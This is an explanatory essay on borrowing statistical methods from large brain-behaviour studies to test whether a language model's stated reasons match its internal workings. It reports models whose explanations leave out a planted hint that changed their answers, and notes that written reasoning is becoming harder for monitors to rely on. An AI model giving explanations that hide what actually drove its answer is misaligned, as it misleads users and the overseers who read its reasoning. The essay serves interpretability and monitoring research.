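# Using the methods of large brain-behaviour studies to test whether an AI model's stated reasons match its internal workings

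## What brain-behaviour studies measure, and what it means for a stated reason to be true of a model

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, readily give reasons for their answers. Developers read those reasons to find faults, auditors to judge whether a model decided on proper grounds, and users to decide how far to trust it. These uses make sense only if the stated reason has some connection with the computation that produced the answer. Methods from neuroscience could help test that connection. Large studies have related brain measurements to behaviour across thousands of people, and have exposed many of the ways researchers can misinterpret such relations. A language model is in one respect easier to study than a brain, because a researcher who has a copy of it can record every number it computes.

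Suppose a researcher adds a sentence to a multiple-choice question saying that a domain expert has reviewed it and concluded that the answer is (B), which is wrong. The model, which usually picks another option, now picks (B). When asked why, it writes a few lines about the subject matter and doesn't mention the expert. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, ran this test on four small open models. The added sentence raised the rate of the wrong answer by 64 to 68 percentage points, but in three of the models at most 1.8 per cent of explanations credited it.

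There are two possible reasons for the omission. The computation that produced the explanation may not have used the internal effects of the expert's sentence, and may have justified (B) by working from the answer already written. Or it may have used those effects and still produced text that doesn't name the expert. The transcript would be the same either way, so a researcher couldn't distinguish the two from any number of transcripts. An explanation that does name the expert settles little more, because the expert's sentence is still in the prompt and could be repeated from there. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a model that mentions a hint only when checking its finished answer, although the hint had not influenced the reasoning behind that answer.

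Psychologists have met the same difficulty in people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied it when the interviewer suggested it. Another of their studies more closely resembles the planted hint. Students memorised word pairs, including "ocean-moon", which was meant to prompt the answer "Tide" when they were later asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of the target answers from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

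Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people build such reports from general theories about what usually causes what. Later psychologists disputed how widely that conclusion applies. For language models, the most important part of the argument is about accurate reports. A person whose theory happens to fit the case will name the true cause, even with no more access to their own mental processes than someone who names a false one. A model can draw on many such theories from the human explanations it was trained on, so an accurate report is weak evidence that it has access to its internal workings.

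### People in rows, measurements in columns

A brain-wide association study, or BWAS, correlates differences between people in brain structure or function with differences in their behaviour, traits or circumstances. Its data can be pictured as a wide table with a row for each person and a column for each measurement. In *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022) drew the rows for their main analysis from a study of 11,874 children aged nine and ten. Some columns held the thickness of the cortex at different places. Others held resting-state functional connectivity, which is how closely activity in two brain regions rises and falls together while the child lies in the scanner with no task. For part of their work, the researchers divided the cortex into 333 regions, which gives 55,278 pairs. Another 41 columns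 covered demographics, cognition and mental health, including the total score on a battery of cognitive tests and a checklist of behaviour problems.

The basic analysis computes the correlation, r, between one brain column and one trait column. This is the covariance of the two columns divided by the product of their standard deviations. It ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. The analyst repeats the calculation for each pair of brain and trait columns, which produced about 11 million correlations in the children's data.

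Such a correlation compares different people and doesn't test whether thickening a child's cortex would raise their test score. Marek and colleagues therefore separate BWAS from studies of brain lesions, interventions and changes within one person, all of which tend to find larger effects. The strongest single link that replicated in their data was a correlation of 0.16.

The proposed transfer keeps the table and changes what fills it.

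| | Brain-wide association study | Study of a model's stated reasons |
|---|---|---|
| One row | A person | A case: one prompt, with its answer and explanation |
| Internal columns | Cortical thickness, connectivity between regions | Activity of a neuron, a learned feature, a probe score |
| Outward columns | Test scores, symptoms, circumstances | Reasons given, as text, ratings or weights |
| A correlation means | People who differ in the brain measure also differ in the trait | Cases that differ in the internal variable also differ in the reason given |
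| Can the researcher alter the internal column? | Seldom | Yes, case by case |

The usual BWAS needs only two kinds of data column, one for brain measures and one for traits. A study of stated reasons also needs a column for the model's answer, because it tests whether the stated reason corresponds to the variable that drove that answer.

### What a researcher can measure and change inside a model

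A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, it passes a long list of numbers, called activations, through a stack of layers. A neuron is a single unit in a layer, and its activity is one number. Neurons are convenient to use as columns in a data table, but a concept may be spread over many of them, so researchers have been looking for better units.

The sparse autoencoder is the best-known attempt. It is a second, smaller network that learns to approximate an activation vector h as a sum of learned directions, h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where b is a constant, each d is a direction, and nearly all the strengths f are zero for any given input. Each direction with its strength is called a feature, and one layer may yield thousands. People can often name a feature by looking at the texts on which it is active. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*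 (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) warns that many of these features may have no causal role or be illusory. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds that the decomposition is not unique, so another autoencoder may split the same activity into different features.

To use a probe, a researcher first picks a property, such as whether the prompt contains an expert's opinion. A typical probe is a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the activations, w·h + b, and turns it into a probability that the property is present. The researcher fits the weights on labelled examples. If the probe then does well on new examples, the information is present in the activations.

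A brain or a model may hold information without using it. Hu and colleagues cite work on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from much of the visual system, but only some of those areas predicted how people categorised it. The problem is especially serious for the planted hint, because its words are in the prompt and a probe would very likely find them even if the model didn't use them.

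To learn whether the model uses a variable, a researcher has to change it, and there are three common ways to do this. Ablation removes a component, for instance by setting a neuron to zero or by subtracting the part of h along a chosen direction. Patching copies activity from another run. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models for self-consistency, gives a small example in which the model completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France". The researcher overwrites the activations at one layer and token with those from the same prompt about Rome, then checks whether the output changes to "Italy". Steering adds a multiple of a direction to h, giving h + αd, to push the variable up or down.

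None of the three is quite as straightforward as it sounds. Hu and colleagues point out that later parts of the network can partly make up for an ablation, so a component that mattered may appear to matter less than it did.

### Reasons written before the answer and after it

The word "explanation" covers two kinds of text. A chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes before its answer. Because the model computes each new token from the text so far, this reasoning can affect the answer. An after-the-fact explanation, as in the expert example, is written once the answer is fixed, so it cannot have affected the answer.

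Chains of thought also leave out hints, and how often they do depends heavily on the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent.

Omissions of this kind matter in practice now that companies run models as agents on long tasks. Typically, one AI system monitors another by reading its actions and reasoning text, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute's tests of unreleased models indicate that several properties this monitoring depends on are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says some are weakening faster than the institute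 had anticipated. Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI expect the trend to continue as models scale (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026). Better base models can solve more without writing anything down, and later training can leave a model more able to control what its reasoning shows. If the written record is becoming less dependable, a way to check it against the model's internals is more useful than before.

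A test of a model's stated reasons has to measure their faithfulness, which is how accurately they reflect the process behind the decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people. People often find a model's explanation persuasive even when the answer is wrong, so their ratings cannot be used to measure faithfulness.

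Papers differ in what they mean by a "faithful" report. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, call a report faithful if it matches the model's behaviour, and grounded if it arises from the process it describes. They trained a model to choose products on behalf of 100 fictitious characters, each with hidden numerical preferences, and then asked it to state those preferences as weights. Partway through training, the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the hidden preferences, but its stated weights had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. Later in the same run, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. This shows that the stated weights came to match the model's behaviour, but the researchers had to examine the network's internal workings to find out whether the reports were also grounded.

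### Two diagrams and four claims

Five symbols are enough to state the problem exactly.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the expert example |
|---|---|---|
| C | Cue: a sentence inserted to push the answer | "An expert concluded (B)" |
| H | Internal variable: any quantity computed from activations | A probe score for the option the expert named |
| Y | Answer | (B) |
| R | Reported reason, as text, a rating or a set of weights | How much weight the explanation gives the expert |
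| Z | Covariates: other measured properties of the case | Length and difficulty of the question |

The two histories of the omitted expert now become two causal diagrams, in which an arrow means "affects".

- **Shared cause:** C → H, then H → Y and also H → R. The variable that drove the answer feeds the report directly.
- **Reconstruction:** C → H → Y → R. The variable drives the answer, and the report depends on the answer alone.

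It is very hard to separate these possibilities using correlations. Suppose reconstruction is true, the effects are linear, and H correlates with Y at 0.8 and Y with R at 0.7. Then H and R correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, more than three times the strongest replicated link in the children's brain data, even though no arrow runs directly from H to R. Real cases are harder still, because the model usually writes its explanation with the whole prompt in view. The text of C can then affect R through a second reading, which bypasses the H that shaped the answer.

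The conclusions a study can justify depend on which of the four claims below it has tested. The claims are listed from weakest to strongest. The notation do(H = h) means that the researcher sets H to the value h, whereas an ordinary correlation uses only observed values of H.

1. H is decodable: a probe can read it from activations outside the data used to fit the probe.
2. H correlates with R across cases.
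3. Changing H changes Y: the distribution of answers under do(H = h) differs from that under do(H = h′).
4. Changing the same H changes R with Y held fixed: the reports differ between do(H = h) and do(H = h′) although the answer is the same in both.

Eftekharizadeh states a similar warning as a chain of inequalities, "present ≠ attributed ≠ perturbable ≠ causally used", and builds a separate control for each step that researchers tend to skip.

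A report tracks an internal variable H when H drove the answer and the report changes with H, both across cases and when someone alters H. Tracking therefore requires claims 3 and 4 to hold for the same H. If changing H changes the answer but not the report, H is a real cause of the answer that the report fails to reflect. A failure that is easier to miss occurs when changing H changes the report but not the answer. The explanation then draws on something inside the model that played no part in the decision, so it would look like introspection but misinform anyone who relied on it.

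The researcher can easily hold Y fixed by writing the same answer into the conversation before asking for the reason, whatever has been done to H. A change in H then cannot affect the report by changing the answer. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) sets much the same requirement in its criteria for an introspective report. These include grounding, meaning that a change in the internal property would change the report, and internality, meaning that the model does not infer its own state from text it has already produced.

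Results that seem to establish claim 4 often don't quite do so. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict how its answer would change if a hint were removed, then patched activations at many layers and token positions. The patches that shifted the answer also shifted the explanation, and the two effects had a correlation of 0.89. This is good evidence that the model produces answers and explanations using some of the same internal processes. But because the patches changed both, the model may have worked out the answer again while producing the explanation, and based the explanation on that new answer.

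An intervention can also make a model give a correct report that doesn't depend on the internal state it describes, which is called causal bypassing. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) describes how this happens in small models when researchers steer the activations towards a concept and then ask whether the model detects an injected thought. The steering can make a small model more likely to answer yes to any question. To check for this, researchers can also ask a control question whose correct answer is plainly no. If steering increases the model's tendency to say yes as much on the control question as on the question about the injected thought, its yes is no evidence about its internal state.

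## Choosing the subjects and the sample size

To test any of the four claims, a researcher must decide what to count as a subject and how many to collect. Brain researchers misjudged the number for years. Marek and colleagues report that the median neuroimaging study has had about 25 participants and that scanning costs roughly $1,000 an hour. Two of them learned by accident that much larger samples can also mislead. Bhandari (2022), in *For accuracy, brain studies of complex behavior require thousands of people*, recounts that they found a significant correlation with cognitive ability in 1,000 children but couldn't reproduce it in another 1,000.

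### Brain correlations in 50,000 people

To find out why, the team used three datasets with about 50,000 people in total: the children's study, the Human Connectome Project with 1,200 young adults, and the UK Biobank with 35,735 people aged 40 to 69. Head movement distorts scans, so the main analysis included only the 3,928 children with enough clean data. Half of the correlations in that group were 0.01 or less in size, and the top 1 per cent exceeded 0.06. Predictions that combined many brain measures did better than the strongest replicated link, the 0.16 mentioned earlier.

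Chance alone would produce much of this pattern. When two variables are unrelated, r varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, which is 0.016 for 3,928 children. Half of all correlations would then be more than 0.011 from zero, which is about the observed median, and 1 per cent would be more than 0.041 from zero. The evidence for real associations is that the largest 1 per cent of observed correlations start at 0.06, higher than chance would produce.

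Correlations vary more in smaller samples. Marek and colleagues cut each dataset down to 900 people and correlated brain connectivity with a test of reasoning. The strongest 1 per cent of correlations exceeded 0.11 in the children, 0.12 in the young adults and 0.09 in the UK Biobank, while noise alone would put that cutoff at about 0.086. With 25 people, the 99 per cent interval around a correlation was ±0.52, so two groups of 25 drawn from the same children could support opposite conclusions.

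The team also split the children into halves of 1,964 and counted an association as replicated when it was significant (P < 0.05) and had the same sign in both halves. A quarter of the replication attempts succeeded. With fewer than 500 children per half, which is still large for the field, about 5 per cent did.

### How significance tests select exaggerated effects

Suppose the true correlation is 0.06 and a study has 25 participants. To reach P < 0.05, the observed correlation must be at least 0.40 in either direction. Every significant result therefore overstates the correlation more than sixfold or has the wrong sign. Studies with estimates close to 0.06 find nothing significant and are less likely to be published. When someone repeats a published study, the new estimate tends to be closer to 0.06, and the replication fails even if neither team made a mistake.

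Researchers who run many tests have good reason to use a stricter threshold, but the small correlations that pass it are more exaggerated. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gave a threshold of about P < 10⁻⁷ in the brain data. With 1,000 participants, this raises the smallest significant correlation from 0.062 to about 0.167. A true correlation of 0.06 can pass the first threshold if chance raises it slightly, but can pass the second only if chance nearly triples it.

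In a small sample, correcting for many tests reduces false positives, but it also makes a significant result less likely to replicate, and the associations that remain significant are more exaggerated on average. Marek and colleagues describe this as a paradox. Relaxing the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because more of the significant results then have the wrong sign. Even with 1,000 participants, they found that studies missed at least three quarters of the associations that were significant in the full sample, and that half of the associations those studies did find significant were at least double their full-sample size. A sample large enough for the threshold helps, as does a shorter list of tests, which allows a milder threshold.

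### How many subjects a correlation needs

Power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size. For a correlation, the usual calculation starts from Fisher's transformation, atanh r, which has an approximately normal distribution with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3). The estimate has to exceed zero by z_α standard errors to be significant. For this to happen with the desired power, the true value has to lie a further z_power standard errors beyond the threshold. Setting atanh r equal to (z_α + z_power)/√(n − 3) and solving for n gives:

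n = ((z_α + z_power) / atanh r)² + 3

For 80 per cent power, z_power is 0.84. In a two-sided test, z_α is 1.96 at P = 0.05 and 5.33 at P = 10⁻⁷.

| True correlation | Subjects needed at P = 0.05 | Subjects needed at P = 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | about 2,200 | about 10,500 |
| 0.16 | about 300 | about 1,500 |
| 0.30 | about 85 | about 400 |

Marek and colleagues calculated required samples of 2,200 and 9,500 subjects for r = 0.06. The required sample grows roughly with 1/r², so a correlation five times larger needs about one twenty-fifth as many subjects. A study of stated reasons may find correlations of 0.3 or more, but the brain data can't show whether it will, so the planner has to run a pilot. The correlation for the pilot's strongest feature is a poor estimate of r, because the researcher picked that feature for its large correlation. It is safer to base the sample size on the smallest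 correlation that would matter to the conclusion.

Some researchers estimate power by drawing repeated samples from the data they already have. Burns, Fracasso and Rousselet (2025) tested this method in *Bias in data-driven replicability analysis of univariate brain-wide association studies*, using simulated data for 1,000 people whose brain measures had no relation to their behaviour. Redrawing 1,000 people at a time from these data gave an apparent power of 63 per cent, whereas fresh samples would have given 5 per cent. The estimate was too high because the method treated chance correlations in the original sample as real effects.

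Using this method, Marek and colleagues got 68 per cent power at the strict threshold for the 3,928 children. Drawing 4,000 people from the far larger UK Biobank gave about 1 per cent. Burns and colleagues conclude that studies testing each association separately need tens of thousands of people, and they advise redrawing no more than a tenth of a dataset. The formula supports their scepticism, giving only about 6 per cent power at P = 10⁻⁷ for 3,928 children and a true correlation of 0.06. Someone studying a language model can avoid the problem by writing new prompts.

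### What counts as a subject

In the children's data a subject is obviously a child. A language model offers several candidates, and they support different conclusions.

| Subject | What differs between subjects | Conclusion a correlation can support |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The question, and perhaps the cue | In this model, prompts with more of H also get different reasons |
| Conversation | The whole exchange | In this model, the same holds across conversations of this kind |
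| Training seed | The random numbers used in training | The relation holds for networks trained by this recipe |
| Model | Design, training data, developer | The relation holds across models of this kind |

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) distinguishes three units that are easy to confuse in a spreadsheet of responses. The unit of observation is one response. The experimental unit is the smallest thing the researcher independently samples or manipulates, such as a prompt condition. The unit of analysis is the level at which the researcher draws the conclusion. If a researcher runs each of five models 20 times and averages each model's runs, there are 100 observations but only five units of analysis.

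Running one prompt many times is the easiest way to add data, but it supports the narrowest conclusion, which is how often the model mentions the expert in response to that one question. If each run starts with a fresh context, the responses may be independent draws from what the model would write for that prompt. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that they are still not like responses from different people, because they share the same parameters and training history.

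Using different prompts supports a conclusion about prompts only if they really are different. If a researcher attaches the same sentence about an expert to 1,000 questions, the study has 1,000 questions but only one cue. The results can't show whether the model responds to expert opinion or to that particular wording. To generalise about expert cues, the researcher has to write many of them and treat each wording as a subject too.

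Networks that differ only in their training seed are the closest equivalent to siblings. The seed sets the random numbers used in training, such as the starting weights, so a researcher can train several networks on identical data with different seeds and compare them. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) trained image-recognition networks that differed only in their starting weights. The networks classified images about equally well, but their internal representations differed substantially.

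Small language models vary in a similar way. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) describes versions of Pythia-14M, a tiny open model, trained from different seeds. They learned to resolve ambiguous words along much the same path, but the attention heads most involved (the components that move information between tokens) sat in different layers. This makes it hard to use seeds as rows, because neuron 512 in one network has no particular relation to neuron 512 in another, whereas brain regions correspond roughly from child to child. Before correlating across seeds, the researcher has to define H by what it does, for example as the score of a probe trained separately in each network for the same property.

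What a sample of models can show also depends on what the random seed changed. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) reports on 200 models that differed only in seed, a larger sample than many brain studies have. The researchers fine-tuned all of them from the same pretrained network, and the seed affected only the order of the texts, which neurons were temporarily switched off during training, and the starting weights of the final classifier. The sample is therefore good evidence about fine-tuning that network, but weak evidence about networks pretrained from scratch.

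Using whole models as subjects is the most ambitious option, and it offers the fewest subjects. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) notes that few models are available with several training seeds, and that the available models are not a representative sample of possible ones, because companies and laboratories built them for their own purposes. A correlation across today's public models may therefore be accurate for those models but of little use in predicting the next one.

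### Eight thousand responses and eight models

A common error is to analyse responses as if each were a separate subject when the conclusion concerns something larger. Statisticians call it pseudoreplication, or false replication. The size of the error depends on the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the total variance that lies between groups:

ρ = variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance within groups)

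If all replies in a conversation are identical, ρ is 1 and the replies after the first add no information. If they resemble each other no more than replies from different conversations do, ρ is 0. The design effect is the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance of an average. For groups of equal size m, it is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, a formula that *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) takes from Kish's 1965 work on surveys. Dividing the number of replies by the design effect gives the number of independent replies that would carry the same information.

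Suppose a study collects 8,000 responses, ten from each of 800 conversations, and responses from the same conversation have a correlation of ρ = 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the effective sample size is 8,000/3.7, or about 2,160. Collecting 100 responses per conversation would raise the total to 80,000 but the effective sample size to only about 2,600. With 800 conversations, the effective sample size can't exceed 800/0.3, or about 2,670, however many responses the researcher adds.

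The formula is exact for an average. For a correlation between H and R, ρ is roughly the product of the two variables' intraclass correlations. The calculation still holds if the researcher measures H once per conversation, because H's intraclass correlation is then 1. The loss is smaller if H varies a good deal from reply to reply.

Losses of this size occur in practice. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, collected 2,400 responses, 20 to each prompt. The intraclass correlation was 0.258 and the design effect 5.90, so the responses carried as much information as about 407 independent ones. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), which studies a model's internals, follows the better practice of using clusters of prompts as the unit of analysis. In one experiment, a fine-tuned model produced 2,100 judged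 answers, but the evaluation counted them as 83 clusters. The study therefore has 83 subjects for conclusions about prompts but only one for conclusions about models, because all the measurements came from a single model with 14 billion parameters.

Suppose the 8,000 responses came from eight models. The 2,160 may be a fair sample size for conclusions about those eight models, but for conclusions about language models in general, the sample size is eight. A correlation across eight subjects has to reach about 0.71 to be significant at P < 0.05, and the study has 80 per cent power only if the true correlation is about 0.85 or higher. Collecting another million responses would make the estimate of each model's average more precise but would not change either figure.

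Several statistical methods account for grouping. The simplest is to average the responses within each conversation and analyse the 800 averages. Clustered standard errors, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for groups of related test questions, keep all the rows and estimate from the data how much the grouping matters. Multilevel models estimate the variation at each level separately.

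All three support only unreliable conclusions about models when a study includes few of them. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, tests designed to have a 5 per cent false-positive rate actually have a rate of 8 to 12 per cent when the panel contains 11 to 20 models. Lin advises researchers with fewer than five models to treat comparisons between them as descriptions of those models only. Most studies of stated reasons will realistically be in this position, so the sensible design is to test one or a few models with many independently written prompts.

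### Getting more from each subject

A study can gain power by using more subjects or by measuring each one better. Ooi, Orban and colleagues (2025), in *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies*, examined how well brain connectivity predicted 76 traits in nine datasets as they varied the number of people and the scanning time per person. Up to about 20 minutes, doubling the scanning time improved prediction nearly as much as doubling the number of people. Beyond that, doubling the number of people improved it more. With 200 people scanned for 14 minutes each, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.33. Increasing the number of people to 700 raised it to 0.45, while scanning the original 200 for 58 minutes raised it only to 0.40.

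Ooi and colleagues explain this with two sources of error, one proportional to 1/N and the other to 1/(N × T), so longer scans reduce only the second. The design effect has the same structure. With N conversations and m replies from each, the variance of an average is proportional to ρ/N + (1 − ρ)/(N × m), so extra replies per conversation reduce only the second term.

Every new participant in a brain study has to be recruited and tested, which is why Ooi and colleagues found 30-minute scans 22 per cent cheaper on average than 10-minute scans for the same accuracy. A new prompt, however, costs almost nothing. With ρ = 0.3, one reply from each of 8,000 conversations is worth 8,000 independent replies, while ten replies from each of 800 conversations are worth only about 2,160. The model's activations don't need longer measurement either, because the same text run through the same model gives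 the same activations, apart from small rounding differences. Repetition is useful mainly for the explanation, because when the model samples its words at random, a single explanation may be untypical.

Researchers can also strengthen the correlation by choosing subjects who differ more in H. For a straight-line relation with slope β, r = βσ_H / √(β²σ_H² + σ_e²), where σ_H is the standard deviation of H and σ_e is the standard deviation of everything else that affects R. If r is 0.3, doubling the spread of H raises it to about 0.53 and cuts the required sample from 85 to about 25. *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies* (Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues, 2024) tested this on the relation between age and grey matter volume. Sampling mostly the youngest and oldest people in the UK Biobank gave a standardised effect 60 per cent larger than sampling a bell-shaped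 spread of ages did. Fewer than 100 people were then enough for 80 per cent replicability, instead of about 200.

With a network, this means computing H for a very large pool of prompts and asking for explanations mainly where H is high or low. This method can miss a relation that rises and then falls. The resulting r also describes only the selected prompts, so the researcher has to reweight them to estimate the correlation in the original pool.

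Measuring the same subjects repeatedly does not reliably strengthen an association. In a dataset on Alzheimer's disease, Kang and colleagues found that a second scan raised the standardised effect of age by 156 per cent, and that further scans added little. In the children's data, follow-up scans weakened many associations with brain structure. Differences in brain volume between children tended to go with differences in their test scores, but changes in one child's brain had little relation to changes in that child's score. The usual statistical models average these two relations, and estimating them separately avoids the problem. Studies of prompts and models also need separate estimates, because a correlation between models can even have the opposite sign to the correlation within each model.

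The largest gains come from measuring the same subject before and after changing something. Burns and colleagues cite an estimate that a correlation across people may have as little as 5 to 10 per cent of the power of a within-person comparison with the same number of participants. Marek and colleagues also urge neuroscientists to follow the same people over time and intervene, for instance with medication or brain stimulation. Such studies are slow in people and limited by ethics, but they are much easier to run on a network. The researcher can run the same prompt with and without the cue, or with H altered and unaltered. Each prompt then serves as its own control, so differences in difficulty between questions largely cancel out. *Who Gets Named* compared models on identical prompts in this way, and grouping by prompt improved precision.

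Suppose the planted expert moves 64 per cent of answers to the wrong option and none away from it. A sign test, which counts changes in each direction, reaches P < 0.05 with six changes all in the same direction, and 11 independently written questions give a better than 80 per cent chance of at least six. If 1.8 per cent of explanations credit the expert when the cue is present and none do when it is absent, the same test needs about 440 questions. The sample size should be based on the effect on the explanations, because it is the smaller of the two.

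## Measuring the reported reason and the internal variable

The planted expert's effect on the explanations may look small partly because the study scores each explanation only as crediting the expert or not, which misses any smaller influence. A finer score might require fewer questions, but it could reflect something other than the intended cause. The researcher also has to decide which of the network's many internal numbers to call H.

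### Four ways to score an explanation

| Measure of R | What the researcher records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | Whether the explanation names a known cause | How much the cause mattered, and any cause nobody planted |
| Numeric rating | The model's number for one influence or state | Whether the number follows that state or the wording around the question |
| Stated attribute weights | The model's number for each property of the options | Causes that aren't on the list |
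| Prediction gain | How much the explanation helps an observer predict the model's other answers | Whether the explanation came from the model's internals or from a good general theory |

The simplest method is to record whether an explanation mentions the planted cue. Because the researcher planted it, there is a known cause to compare the explanation with. But a passing reference to the expert scores the same as a statement that the expert settled the matter, and a careless keyword search will also count an explanation that denies the expert had any influence. The method also works only if the cue changes the model's answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, point out that fewer cues mislead models as they improve, which leaves few answers whose cause the researcher knows. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, observe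 that these tests show whether a model volunteers a cause. A model that leaves one out may still be able to report it when asked.

Asking for a number avoids this problem and gives a graded score, but the wording around the question can affect the number. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave four commercial models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, an impossible data-submission task and required them to rate their distress from 1 to 7 with every action. They could also use a tool whose description promised relief from "processing strain" but which did nothing to the task. Ratings fell by 1.17 points on average right after a model used it, although none of the study's 200 runs succeeded. A tool with a neutral description produced smaller drops. In two of the four models, the effect persisted despite an explicit instruction to ignore the tool's wording.

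These ratings didn't track progress on the task. Szeider adds that they may still have accurately tracked some internal state that the tool's description had altered. The ratings alone can't show whether they did, so a study of this kind also needs H.

### Comparing stated weights with choices

Stated weights give the researcher more to check, because the model has to put a number on every property of the options. Plunkett and colleagues compared such weights with the choices of GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom faced one type of decision: Macbeth chose between flats, for instance, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options always differed in the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height for the flats. For each character the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and 100, and the character preferred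 the option with the higher total:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Each w is the weight on an attribute, and each x is the option's value on that attribute, rescaled so that attributes are comparable. The researchers fine-tuned both models on 5,000 of these choices, 50 per character, and did not include the weights in the training data.

To find out what the models had learned, the researchers had them make another 50 choices for each character, then fitted a logistic regression that predicts the choice from the differences between the options. Its coefficients are the weights the model "used", in the sense that they best account for its choices. The researchers also asked each model to consider ten more decisions per character and state only how heavily it was weighting each attribute, then averaged the ten answers. No conversation contained both choices and stated weights, so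 a model couldn't work out its weights from its earlier choices.

| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Intended weights and used weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights stated by the original model and weights used by the fine-tuned one | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Stated and used weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Stated and used weights, after training in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The comparison with the original models helps rule out common sense as the reason the reports matched the choices. A model that had only half learned Macbeth's odd tastes might assume that people like high ceilings, both when choosing and when reporting, and its reports would then match its choices. If so, the original models should also have been able to guess the weights used in the choices, but they couldn't.

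To train the models to report their weights, Plunkett and colleagues gave them the correct weights for half the characters, tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. They also tested the models on 100 new characters for whom the models had no instilled preferences. Training on the original characters raised the correlation for the new ones from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini. The models had therefore learned something more general than reciting instilled weights.

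However, the researchers inferred the weights the models used from behaviour, not from the networks' activations. Their result relates R to a summary of many answers Y, and they didn't measure H. Fine-tuning may have taught the models to describe themselves accurately as a side effect, and Plunkett and colleagues say they didn't test whether the models were introspecting.

People can do about as well at this task. Plunkett and colleagues cite correlations of up to about 0.80 between the weights people state and the weights they use. The shoppers who denied that position had affected their choice of stockings did far worse. *Worth the Weight* compares people and models directly. In two studies, 436 people and four models chose between homes that differed in six attributes, then stated how much weight they believed they had given each attribute. ChatGPT-4o's stated weights matched its choices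 less well than people's did, while those of three more advanced models, ChatGPT-5, Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched at least as well as people's. Because the choices came first, a model that still had them in its context could have estimated its weights from them, as any observer could.

A strong correlation across many decisions can also hide errors about individual ones. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two options and name the attribute that mattered most. In one set of problems, the options were drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. They fitted a logistic regression to each model's choices on 400 problems. On a new problem, an attribute's contribution is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the options on that attribute. The inferred driver is the attribute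 that contributes most to the predicted choice. The regressions predicted 80.4 per cent of choices on new problems, but the models named the inferred driver only 61.0 per cent of the time.

Some of that gap comes from the scoring. When two attributes contribute almost equally, naming the second-largest counts as an error. The attribute the model named differed from the regression's top attribute in 42 per cent of cases where the top two contributions were closest, and in 11 per cent where they were furthest apart. The models also did not name attributes at random. When the researchers replaced durability with an irrelevant property, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models named it in at most 0.3 per cent of cases.

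Other errors seem to be real. Freedman and Toni took 314 cases in which the attribute the model stated differed from the one a regression inferred was driving its choice, and removed one or the other from the prompt. Removing the inferred attribute changed the choice in 59 per cent of cases, and removing the stated one changed it in 36 per cent, so the regression had more often found the attribute with the larger effect. Asking the model for the weights of all the attributes, rather than only for the most important one, avoids the problem of near-ties and loses less information.

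### Testing whether an explanation predicts other answers

Mayne and colleagues score an explanation by whether it helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. In one of their tasks, a model judges from a short description whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model, the observer, sees the question and the answer and predicts the first model's judgement of a slightly different patient. It then makes the prediction again with the explanation in view. With A for the observer's accuracy, the score is:

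gain = (A with explanation − A without) / (1 − A without)

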